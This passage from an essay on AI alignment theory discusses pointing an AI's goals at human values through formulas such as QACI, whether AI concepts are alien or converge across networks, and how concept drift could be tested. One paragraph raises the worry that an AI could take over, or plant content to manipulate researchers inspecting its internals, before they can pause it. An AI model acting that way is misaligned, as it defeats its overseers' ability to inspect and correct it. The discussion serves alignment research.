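*The formal goal is a pointer* also expects the AI to understand people, but it uses a formula as the pointer instead of a reference to something inside the AI. It argues that a self-improving AI will develop a very good model of human values whether or not it is aligned, so the formula only has to point to those values, not contain them.

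Orthogonal preferred a formula because an AI's concepts may change as it learns. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects the AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, so that a faithful translation of a human concept would be long in the AI's internal language. Goals expressed in the AI's terms would then diverge from human goals in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, none of the million concepts is the intended one, and the 20 examples select a wrong one that happens to fit them.

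A related worry is that an AI might predict a person by modelling something like quantum fields. This works while the person is present, but when the AI has to infer what an absent person would have wanted, it may rely on stand-ins that merely matched the person's behaviour in the past. One reader replied that this is a failure to generalise, so alignment should get easier as AI systems generalise better. That reply is good where the AI can compare its predictions with what people do, but weaker for an imagined week of reflection, because no observation could reveal a mistake.

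Leake raised an objection when someone suggested looking for an AI's internal representation of QACI. Researchers would have to pause the AI after it had formed the representation but before it could take over or plant something to manipulate whoever looked. She doubts there would be such an interval. Her objection is strongest if one AI becomes powerful very quickly, and weaker if researchers can study a series of gradually more capable models.

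There is some evidence that different networks form matching concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, and note that engineers have successfully merged networks and grafted parts of one onto another. They think this suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. The merging results are the weaker evidence, because engineers often merge versions of the same original network, which we would expect to have similar concepts.

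Such convergence counts against the idea that every AI will have its own alien concepts. It is less relevant to Orthogonal's concern, because today's networks learn from much the same human writing and pictures, and may agree for that reason. Researchers could test the concern more directly by identifying a concept in an early version of an AI and following it through later versions that know much more. They could count how often the versions disagree about what the concept covers, especially in situations an AI has chosen because they score well. The theorem gives reason to expect "temperature" to pass, because many separate observations reveal it. "What the engineer would want after long reflection" is much less likely to pass, because hardly anything we can observe today determines it.
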